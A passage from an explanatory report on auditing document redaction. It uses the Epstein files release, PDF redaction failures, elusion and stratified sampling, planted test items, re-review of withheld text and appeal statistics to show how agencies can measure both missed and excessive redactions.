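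The rule changes proposed in 2026 would also help because they expressly cover exhibits, where the Center found most of the exposed numbers. They would extend full redaction to employer identification numbers in civil and criminal cases, and would keep the existing exemptions. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States.

Requiring filers to remove all nine digits of a Social Security number instead of five makes the rule simpler for software to apply. But most of the exposed numbers were filed in violation of the existing rule, and a stricter rule doesn't help when a lawyer files an exhibit without opening it. The drafts also propose pseudonyms for children but do not address what happens when the child grows up. In a long case, a system would need to know whether to keep calling a person "Applicant 1" after she turns eighteen.

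A separate proposal would have required some material that is exempt from redaction in the trial court to be redacted on appeal. The Justice Department objected to the cost and difficulty of redacting appendices, and the committee on appellate rules has sent the proposal for further study.

### The Epstein files

In November 2025 Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish its Epstein files within 30 days. The law let the department withhold details identifying victims but barred it from withholding anything merely to spare public figures embarrassment. The department could therefore cause serious harm by releasing too much or break the law by releasing too little.

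The Justice Department's first release of Epstein files, in December 2025, contained more than 100,000 pages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Critics objected to the slow pace and the number of deletions. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department was looking at "every single piece of paper" to protect victims. On January 30, 2026, weeks after the deadline, the department published more than three million further pages. CJR's *In the DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026) reports that Blanche called this the final batch, although the department was still withholding millions of files.

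A Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, reported that the release exposed the full names of at least 43 victims. Two lawyers for victims, Brad Edwards and Brittany Henderson, had given the department a list of 350 victims on December 4. They said the government had not run a basic keyword search for those names before publishing the files. In one list of names in the files, the department had redacted ten and left one visible.

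Anyone who recognized a victim's name would have known that the department should hide it, so a lower threshold for withholding would have done little to prevent the leak. The reviewers needed to know whose names to look for, and someone needed to check that they had found them all.

The Justice Department withdrew several thousand documents and media files after lawyers told a New York judge that the release had turned the lives of nearly 100 victims "upside down". The department blamed "technical or human error", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department says it’s taken down Epstein-related files* (2026). Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reports that the department wrote to federal judges in New York days later about its continuing efforts to correct the mistakes. None of these accounts attributes the redactions to AI, though "technical"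 error leaves open what part software played.

The same release also hid too much. Staff had instructions to redact only information about victims and their families, but in many documents they blacked out other people, including lawyers and public figures, according to The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts*. In some photographs, the department covered too little. It said it meant to cover nudity and any woman who might be a victim, but it left some identifiable women visible as they tried on clothes in dressing rooms. In other photographs, it covered women's faces but left much of their bodies exposed.

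The department could not have fixed both errors with a single threshold. If it had responded to the leaks by hiding anything doubtful, it would have hidden more lawyers and public figures and might still have missed the victims' names. Releasing more in response to the complaints about secrecy would have exposed even more victims. The department had to correct each rule separately and apply it consistently.

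Some people suspect the errors were deliberate. Annie Farmer, who testified in court about the abuse, told NPR that they felt intentional because the department already had the victims' names. Hurried reviewers working separately could also have produced much of the same pattern. A record of who made each redaction, which rule they applied and whether anyone checked it would help a court distinguish between the two explanations.

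### Six versions of one presentation

The Epstein files contained many duplicate emails and investigative records, sometimes with different redactions. According to OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026), one Justice Department presentation about the investigation appeared six times, with different information blocked out in each version.

A reader who finds all six copies can combine them, so a passage stays secret only if every copy hides it. Suppose a different reviewer handles each copy and hides a protected name 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy shows the name is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%, compared with 2% for a single copy.

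Differences between copies also point readers to the sensitive parts. Readers may not notice a name in a long presentation if every version shows it, but if five versions hide the name and one shows it, anyone comparing them can see that someone in the department thought it needed protection.

By contrast, extra copies make over-redaction easier to undo. If each of the six reviewers has a 30% chance of wrongly hiding a harmless sentence, the chance that all six hide it is less than 0.1%. A journalist could recover the sentence from another copy, though someone who found only one version might never know the others existed. Separate decisions are therefore worst for the people the agency most needs to protect, and over-redaction still hurts readers who lack the time or skill to search for duplicates.

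An agency can find exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from each file's contents. Fingerprints won't match two scans of the same letter, or an email and a later reply that quotes it, so the software also has to compare the text. Once the software has grouped the copies, a reviewer can decide on each shared passage once, and the system can apply that decision wherever the passage appears.

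In the example above, grouping reduces the chance of exposing the name from about 11% to 2%, but if the reviewer wrongly hides the harmless sentence, no other copy will reveal it. The agency can use some of the time it saves by skipping the other five reviews to have a second person check the shared decision.

Some copies need different treatment. One copy of an email may have a new reply underneath, or a document may have become public in a court case while another agency still kept its copy confidential. The system should reuse a decision only for identical text and should send any relevant difference in context to a reviewer.

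### Black boxes that leave the text in place

A black rectangle drawn over a sentence in a PDF, the usual format for court filings, can hide the words without removing them from the file. This is because the page may store letters, pictures and drawn shapes as separate objects. Readers may still be able to get the text by searching the file, copying from it or using a screen reader for blind people.

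Scanned documents can have the same defect. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognized text to make the page searchable. If an agency blacks out the image but leaves that layer intact, the file may still contain Maya Ortega's birth date. Comments, earlier drafts and the file's title can also contain text that does not appear on the page.

Even when a name is properly deleted, the width of the box left in its place can help identify the person. A box exactly as wide as a short name rules out many longer ones, particularly when readers already have a list of likely people. Replacing each name with the same standard label, such as "[name]", and laying out the line again removes much of this information.

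In the Center's study of court filings, about 7,500 of the 22,391 exposed numbers, or a third, were ones that filers had tried to hide. The study did not count the numbers that filers concealed successfully, so it does not show what share of redactions fail. A few very large files could also have contributed many of the 7,500.

Better detection would not have protected these numbers, because the filers had already found them. A vendor that measures recall before the software creates the final file will miss such failures. If a system correctly marks 98% of the spans that should be withheld, but 5% of those marks fail to conceal the text, only about 93% of the spans are concealed (0.98 × 0.95).

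### Designing against these failures

A redaction system should first search for the names the agency already has. For the Epstein files, that search would have included the lawyers' list of 350 victims. For Maya's file, it would include the names in the grant database, along with nicknames, former names, email addresses and case numbers.

The list of victims needs protection, since leaking it would be worse than most redaction errors. A victim may share a name with a lawyer in the case, and a misspelled name may not match the list at all. The system should therefore treat a match as a reason to look closely and should keep searching for people who are not on the list.

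The agency should then make one decision per person and apply it across the whole release. This means linking "Maya Ortega", "M. Ortega" and "the applicant" when the documents show that they are the same person. Some names can stay visible. Farmer, for example, has spoken publicly under her own name, so covering it in a published court transcript would protect little. The agency can record such an exception once, with a reason, so reviewers don't have to guess.

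The last check should use the exact file that the agency is about to publish:

1. Extract all of its text, including hidden layers, comments and metadata, and read any text in its images.
2. Search for every name on the protected list and every passage that the system decided to withhold.
3. Compare all copies and related emails for redactions that differ.
4. Compare the file with the original to make sure that no text due for release has disappeared or changed.
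5. Block publication until someone resolves every problem.

The released file should be compared with the original because a blank file would pass a check for leaks alone. The search for leaks also has to follow the decision made for each passage. If the agency has chosen to leave Farmer's name in a public transcript, the software should not block the file just because her name is on the list.

Courts could run part of this check when a filer uploads a document. Even a crude rule that stopped any filing with more than 100 apparent Social Security numbers would probably have caught most of the numbers in the 17 worst files. The typical affected document had fewer than three, so this rule would miss it. The system would also need to check smaller filings for exposed numbers and for text under black boxes.

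If a victim reports an exposed name after publication, the agency should search the whole release for that person and take down every affected copy, which can stop the same mistake from exposing them again. Edwards complained that the Justice Department instead expected victims to search millions of files and find each exposure themselves. The agency should republish the corrected files promptly, because withdrawing a document also hides the parts the public was entitled to read.

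These checks can find only what the agency already knows to look for. They would all miss a nickname that isn't on the list if it appears in a passage no reviewer flagged. The agency would need people to read a sample of the released text to estimate how many such misses remain.

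## How to audit misses and over-redactions

Anyone who opens a released file can find a miss and report the exact page, and the agency can quickly confirm the mistake. Finding an over-redaction requires the unredacted original, which usually only the agency has.

An agency that learns only from complaints will therefore hear far more about its misses than about its over-redactions. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that freedom-of-information officers in some UK public bodies feel they could get into trouble for releasing something, but attract little blame for withholding material that a later review releases, so they withhold when in doubt. Developers who adjust a redaction system after each complaint will train it to withhold when in doubt too.

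The number of complaints is also a poor measure of quality, because it can rise with the number of requests. The UK's Information Commissioner received more than 10,000 freedom-of-information complaints in 2025/26, over 40% more than the year before, according to Local Government Lawyer. But government departments also received 21% more requests in 2025, and Rosenbaum suspects that chatbots helped write many of them. To learn its error rates, an agency has to check samples of both the text it released and the text it withheld.

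### Sampling the released text

E-discovery lawyers look for misses with an elusion test. They read a random sample of the null set, the documents their review marked as not relevant, and count how many are relevant. In redaction, the equivalent of the null set is the released text, and the elusion rate is the share of that text the agency should have withheld.

In a patent dispute over fans worn around the neck, described by Sidley, the court ordered one company, Deal Genius, to run an elusion test on its emails. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the null set held 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones. That is an elusion rate of 0.08%, which suggests about 490 overlooked documents in the whole set. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60 to 1,800.

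An elusion rate can be low even when recall is poor, because it compares the misses with everything released instead of with everything that needed protection. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) gives an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Lawyers sample 1,500 of the 491,500 documents that the review rejected and find 10 relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but it implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the arithmetic holds for any product.

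Rare errors make the problem worse. Suppose an agency releases 100,000 documents, 100 of which contain something it should withhold, a prevalence of 0.1%. The system catches 80 of them, so its true recall is 80%, though the auditor doesn't know this. A random sample of 3,000 documents will contain about three of the 100 on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. If the system caught two of the three, the estimated recall is 67%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 99%. Ahmadia and colleagues note that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents in the sample. At this prevalence, the auditor would need to read 385,000 documents, nearly four times as many as the agency released.

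### Checking doubtful documents more often

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same 3,000 checks. As in recalibration, the auditor draws a separate sample from each score range, but checks a larger share of the riskier ranges. In this example, the system redacted 200 documents and released 800 others with scores just under its threshold.

| Group | Documents | Checked | Found to need redaction |
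|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted by the system | 200 | 200 | 80 |
| Released, doubtful | 800 | 800 | 16 |
| Released, confident | 99,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

The auditor has now found 96 documents that needed redaction, and the system caught 80 of them. Its recall is therefore at most 83%. This limit, which the random sample could not have shown, is enough to reject a vendor's claim of 95%.

The lower limit is much less certain. By the rule of three, if 2,000 checks find nothing, there could still be about 150 misses among the 99,000 confident releases, so recall could be as low as a third. Finding nothing in 12,000 checks would raise the lower limit to about two-thirds. It may take less work to divide the confident releases again using something other than the score. Scanned pages, languages the system handles badly and documents on which two detectors disagree warrant more checks than typed letters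 in English.

The auditor also has to read the redacted documents. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. In this example, 120 of the 200 redacted documents did not need redaction, so the true recall is 80 / 100, or 80%. An auditor who assumed that all 200 needed it would calculate 200 / 220, or 91%, even with a correct count of the 20 misses.

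When an auditor checks some groups of documents more than others, the estimate of misses must correct for it. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives every item some chance of a human check, with a higher chance where the model is less certain, and then divides each correction by that chance. A miss in a document that had a one-in-two chance of selection therefore counts as two misses, and a miss in one that had a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty. The estimate is then right on average, even if the model was uncertain about the wrong documents, but a single miss in a rarely checked group can change it a lot.

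Their formula also shows how far to favor doubtful items. Up to a limit, the best chance of selecting an item for checking rises with the square root of its expected squared error. A document with a 1% chance of containing a miss is a hundred times as likely to contain one as a document with a 0.01% chance, but should be only about ten times as likely to be checked. The researchers developed the method for grading AI models, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what people are checking.

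### Planted items and attempts to identify people

When real sensitive details are too rare to sample, an agency can test the system with invented ones. Staff add made-up names, birth dates and case numbers to working copies of real documents, run the system on the copies and count how many of the planted items it finds. Because staff know where every planted item is, they can measure recall without reading the rest. They destroy the copies afterward so no invented name reaches the public.

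Planting also lets an agency compare miss rates across groups of people. Chen cites work by Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, who found that commercial and open-source masking tools made more errors on names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. An agency could plant 200 names from each community it serves. If the system missed 4 names from one community and 14 from another, the miss rates would be 2% and 7%, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. A random sample of released text might contain too few missed names to reveal such a gap.

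Staff can plant only the kinds of items they have thought of, so recall is likely to be higher on planted items than on real ones. A system may find every invented birth date and still miss "turning 15 on the 14th!" The agency can also use planted misses to test its auditors. If the auditors catch 18 of 20, they are probably overlooking about a tenth of the real misses too, and the agency should raise its estimate to match.

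The agency also needs a person to try identifying people from the details that remain, because sampling and planting don't show whether a reader could do so. The UK's Information Commissioner calls this a "motivated intruder" test. The tester receives the redacted file and internet access, but not the original, and writes down a name for each hidden person and the clues that led to it. A colleague with the original then checks the answers. A correct identification counts as a miss even if every separate redaction followed the rules.

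If the tester correctly names 5 of 50 people, the rate is 10%, with an interval from about 3% to 22%. The clues the tester used may be more useful than the rate. If the tester identified Maya from her deafness and the island, the agency can withhold one of those details and test again. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a neighbor on the island knows things that a hired tester doesn't.

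Software can run a narrower test. Chen describes RedactBuster, a program that guesses what type of item a redaction covers and is right 98.5% of the time. This result shows how much the surrounding words can reveal about deleted text. But knowing that a box covers a person's name is far from knowing whose name it is, and an agency that writes "[name]" over the box discloses the type anyway.

### Re-reviewing what the agency withheld

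To measure over-redactions, someone has to read the text under the boxes. The agency draws a random sample of withheld spans and gives them to a qualified person who had no part in the original decisions. If that person judges that 40 of 400 spans should have been released, the estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.029

If an audit estimates that 10% of redactions are unnecessary, with a margin of error of three percentage points, then a release with 20,000 redactions has about 2,000 unnecessary ones, and probably between 1,400 and 2,600. Narrowing the margin to one point would require a sample of about 3,500 redacted spans.

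Re-reviewing a sample takes little time compared with checking everything. The US health department's AI tool applied 148,813 redactions in a single case. A blind re-review of 400 of them, at a minute each, would take less than seven hours and would give the department an over-redaction rate, which it has not published.

The re-reviewer should not know what the system decided, since people tend to accept a decision they can already see. If every span in the sample was withheld, the reviewer will soon guess this even with the boxes removed. The agency should mix in an equal number of released spans and show all the spans in context, without marks. The released spans also add a few checks for misses.

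Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass after the blind one. The reviewer sees the system's original decision wherever it differs from their own, may change their answer, and records each change. This catches the reviewer's own mistakes, and the record shows how often they deferred to the system. If a reviewer drops most of their objections in the second pass, the agency should have a third person decide the disputed spans without seeing either answer.

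Some of the 40 objections will be matters of opinion, since even two FOIA experts disagreed on one paragraph in six. It helps to separate these from clear errors. If 12 objections involve clear errors, such as a blacked-out office phone number, and 28 depend on how an exemption is read, the rate of clear error is 3%. The agency's lawyers need to rule on the other 28.

The auditor should also measure how much text each error hides. The share of withheld words that should have been public shows this better than the share of spans. For example, a reviewer may agree that the recommendation in Maya's email is exempt but find that the system covered the whole paragraph around it. That redaction counts as correct if the auditor scores by span, but it hides several sentences that FOIA requires the agency to separate and release.

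### Checks by courts and opponents

An agency that audits itself may go easy on its own decisions. In a FOIA lawsuit, the court can require the agency to list each item it withheld, the exemption it claims, and why that exemption applies. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index, after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court ruling. A privilege log serves a similar purpose between the parties to a lawsuit. For the recommendation in Maya's email, an entry might read: "One sentence, official to supervisor, advice on a grant rule not yet decided. Exemption 5. Release would disclose an option while the budget is open."

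The journalist can now argue that the budget has since been released, which she couldn't have done with a plain black box. But she still has to trust that the entry describes the sentence accurately, and an agency can write entries so vague that they fit any sentence.

A federal judge can read the withheld text in private, known as in camera review, to decide whether a redaction is justified. FOIA allows this and puts the burden of justifying the redaction on the agency. In camera review is the most reliable outside check on a single passage, but no judge has time to read 20,000 passages. If the judge reads only a sample, the court should draw it at random, because otherwise the agency could pick its strongest cases.

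### What appeals can measure

Regular figures on appeals show how often decisions to withhold information are reversed. UK central government bodies withheld some or all of the information sought in 24,051 requests in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025). Requesters asked for an internal review of 3,054 of these decisions, and reviewers changed 677, or 27% of those with a known outcome. Rosenbaum reports that the figure has since risen to 28%. Requesters who are still dissatisfied can complain to the Information Commissioner.

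In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) rules on whether agencies may keep old records classified. Its results appear in the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

| Appeal | Outcomes | Decision changed at least in part |
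|---|---|---|
| UK internal reviews, 2024 | About 2,500 requests | 27% |
| UK Information Commissioner, complaints from 2023 | 646 complaints | 24% |
| ISCAP, 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 documents | 75% |
| ISCAP, fiscal year 2024 | 33 documents | 79% |

Agencies were not necessarily wrong about three-quarters of classified records, because people appeal when they have the patience and a reason to expect more. In 2024, three researchers accounted for 820 of the 1,195 appeals waiting for the panel, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). Success also varies with the person appealing. The National Archives reported that between 2015 and 2019 the panel released at least part of 227 of the 244 documents it decided in Peter Pesavento's appeals, but only 66 of 95 in William Burr's.

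The panel's priorities also affect the figures. It gives weight to issues it hasn't decided before and may put first-time appellants ahead of frequent ones. More than half of the docket exists because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), so many appeals have no agency decision to overturn. Appeals can also take over a decade, and a secret worth keeping at the time of the request may be harmless by the time the panel rules.

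In the UK figures, known reversals make up 2.8% of the 24,051 decisions, which is the error rate if every unchallenged decision was correct. If the unchallenged decisions were wrong as often as the challenged ones, about 6,500 decisions were wrong. Appeals alone can't show which estimate is closer. About a quarter of the 24,051 were refusals on grounds of cost, which don't measure how well anyone redacts.

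In fiscal year 2025, US federal agencies withheld at least some information in about 669,000 of the FOIA requests they decided. They also processed 23,108 appeals, some of which were about matters other than withholding. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), which gives these figures, covers the number and speed of appeals but not how many succeeded. The backlog of appeals more than doubled that year, although the average time to decide an appeal fell slightly, from about 97 days to about 94.

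A successful appeal is most useful when it also corrects similar decisions. LLRX complained in 2024 that agencies did not treat the panel's rulings as guidance, so the same disputes kept recurring. Under the procedures ISOO issued in August 2026, panel staff must get confirmation that agencies have added each precedent to their classification guidance. A redaction agency should likewise search its past releases for passages that a new ruling covers.

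### What public bodies record

Few public bodies seem to keep the records that an audit needs. In a December 2025 study, Chen used freedom-of-information requests to ask 44 UK authorities about their redaction policies, tools, training and difficulties. Thirty answered, of which 15 had no formal redaction policy, including 13 of the 17 universities. Six of the 30 described some training, seven said they offered none, and 17 had no record of any. The one authority using AI was introducing Smartbox.ai, with a member of staff checking its proposed redactions.

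Chen did not ask for error rates, so we can't tell from the study whether any authority measures them. But an auditor needs a written rule to judge a redaction against, and half of the authorities that answered had none. The 14 that did not answer may have been no better organized.

Authorities that publish figures mostly count requests. Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure (2026) recorded 237 partial disclosures in 2025 and 44 internal reviews, of which 37 fully upheld the original decision. Those totals help track workload, but they don't show how many passages the department hid, which rules it relied on most, or how many of the 237 disclosures contained a mistake.

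US declassification offers a better model. The National Archives has described a program in which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) visited agencies and graded their recent decisions on three kinds of error: overlooking another agency's sensitive information, exempting information from declassification without good grounds, and referring a record to another agency needlessly. These correspond closely to misses, over-redactions and unnecessary escalations. Because the grade counted all three, an agency could not improve it simply by withholding or referring more.

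### The decision log

To trace an error back to its cause, an agency needs a record of each decision. For "3/14/11" in the shorter version of Maya's email, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Span | Document 4127, page 1, characters 14 to 20 |
| Rule | Exemption 6, personal privacy |
| Score | 5%, recalibrated to 10% |
| Action | Escalated, then withheld |
| Reviewer | R-17 |
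| Model version | 2.3, with the March threshold settings |
| Later correction | None |

If version 2.3 misses dates on scanned forms, the agency can use the log to find every scanned form that version processed and run those again. Auditors can also use it to find a reviewer who withholds twice as much as the others on similar files. Staff should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place so that people can learn from the mistakes. The log also has to include spans that the system considered and released, because otherwise an auditor could trace only the over-redactions.

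A log that copied the withheld text would be worse than most leaks, because it would collect every secret in the release in one place. The entry above therefore gives only the date's position. Replacing the text with a digital fingerprint is not safe for short items. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone with the log could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. Reasons should come from a fixed list of codes, because reviewers who can type freely will eventually include identifying details, such as "birth date of Maya Ortega".

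The agency should store the log apart from the originals, limit who can open either, and record who does. It must also make sure the redaction software doesn't save log entries inside the released PDF. The agency can give outsiders totals by rule and document type, but small totals can identify people. If a school has only one deaf student, for example, readers could guess who is meant by "one redaction for a medical condition" in the school's file, so the agency should merge categories with small totals before publishing.

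### Changing the thresholds

Audit results should be used to adjust the thresholds, based on the same costs that set them. In the earlier FOIA example, a miss cost $2,000, an over-redaction $50 and a review $5, so the system released spans scored below 0.25% and withheld those above 90%. Suppose an audit finds that 1% of the spans scored between 0.1% and 0.25% needed withholding. Releasing one of these costs $20 on average, which is more than a review, so the system should send them to a reviewer and lower its release cutoff to 0.1%. If the audit also finds that 20% of the spans scored between 90% and 95% should have been released, withholding one costs $10 on average. The system should send these to a reviewer too, which raises the withholding cutoff to 95%.

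An agency that audited only misses would have made the first change but not the second. Repeating this over several rounds does damage. The invented figures below are for an agency without reviewers that lowers its single threshold each time an audit finds misses.

| Threshold | Misses | Over-redactions | Cost of misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 20 | 300 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| 1.2% | 12 | 900 | $24,000 | $69,000 |
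| 0.6% | 8 | 2,500 | $16,000 | $141,000 |

The agency's audit covers only the second and fourth columns, so each round looks like an improvement even though total harm rises by more than 150%. Auditing only over-redactions would push the threshold the other way, and each round would expose more people while the agency saw only the gain in openness.

An audit that checks for both misses and over-redactions is still inadequate if it holds them to different standards. Relativity's *Quality control*, a manual page for software that finds personal data after a breach, recommends correcting the detectors for important items such as Social Security numbers until a sample contains no misses. For false alarms, it recommends stopping once a round of corrections removes less than 15% of the flagged documents. That makes sense after a breach, when a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time. In redaction,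 the second rule could end the work while half of the flagged documents are still wrongly flagged, because it measures how much each round removes, not how many errors remain. The first rule is also weaker than it sounds, because a sample of 50 documents with no misses is consistent with a miss rate of up to 6%.

Changing the threshold is often the wrong fix. If 12 of the 16 misses in the doubtful group came from scanned forms, lowering the threshold for every document would black out many harmless typed letters. Sending scanned forms to a reviewer would address most of the misses while blacking out much less harmless text. The agency should also decide before the audit what result would justify a change. One miss in 2,000 checks is alarming if it exposes a child, and the agency should correct that document at once, but finding one miss is nearly the same evidence about the system as finding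 none.
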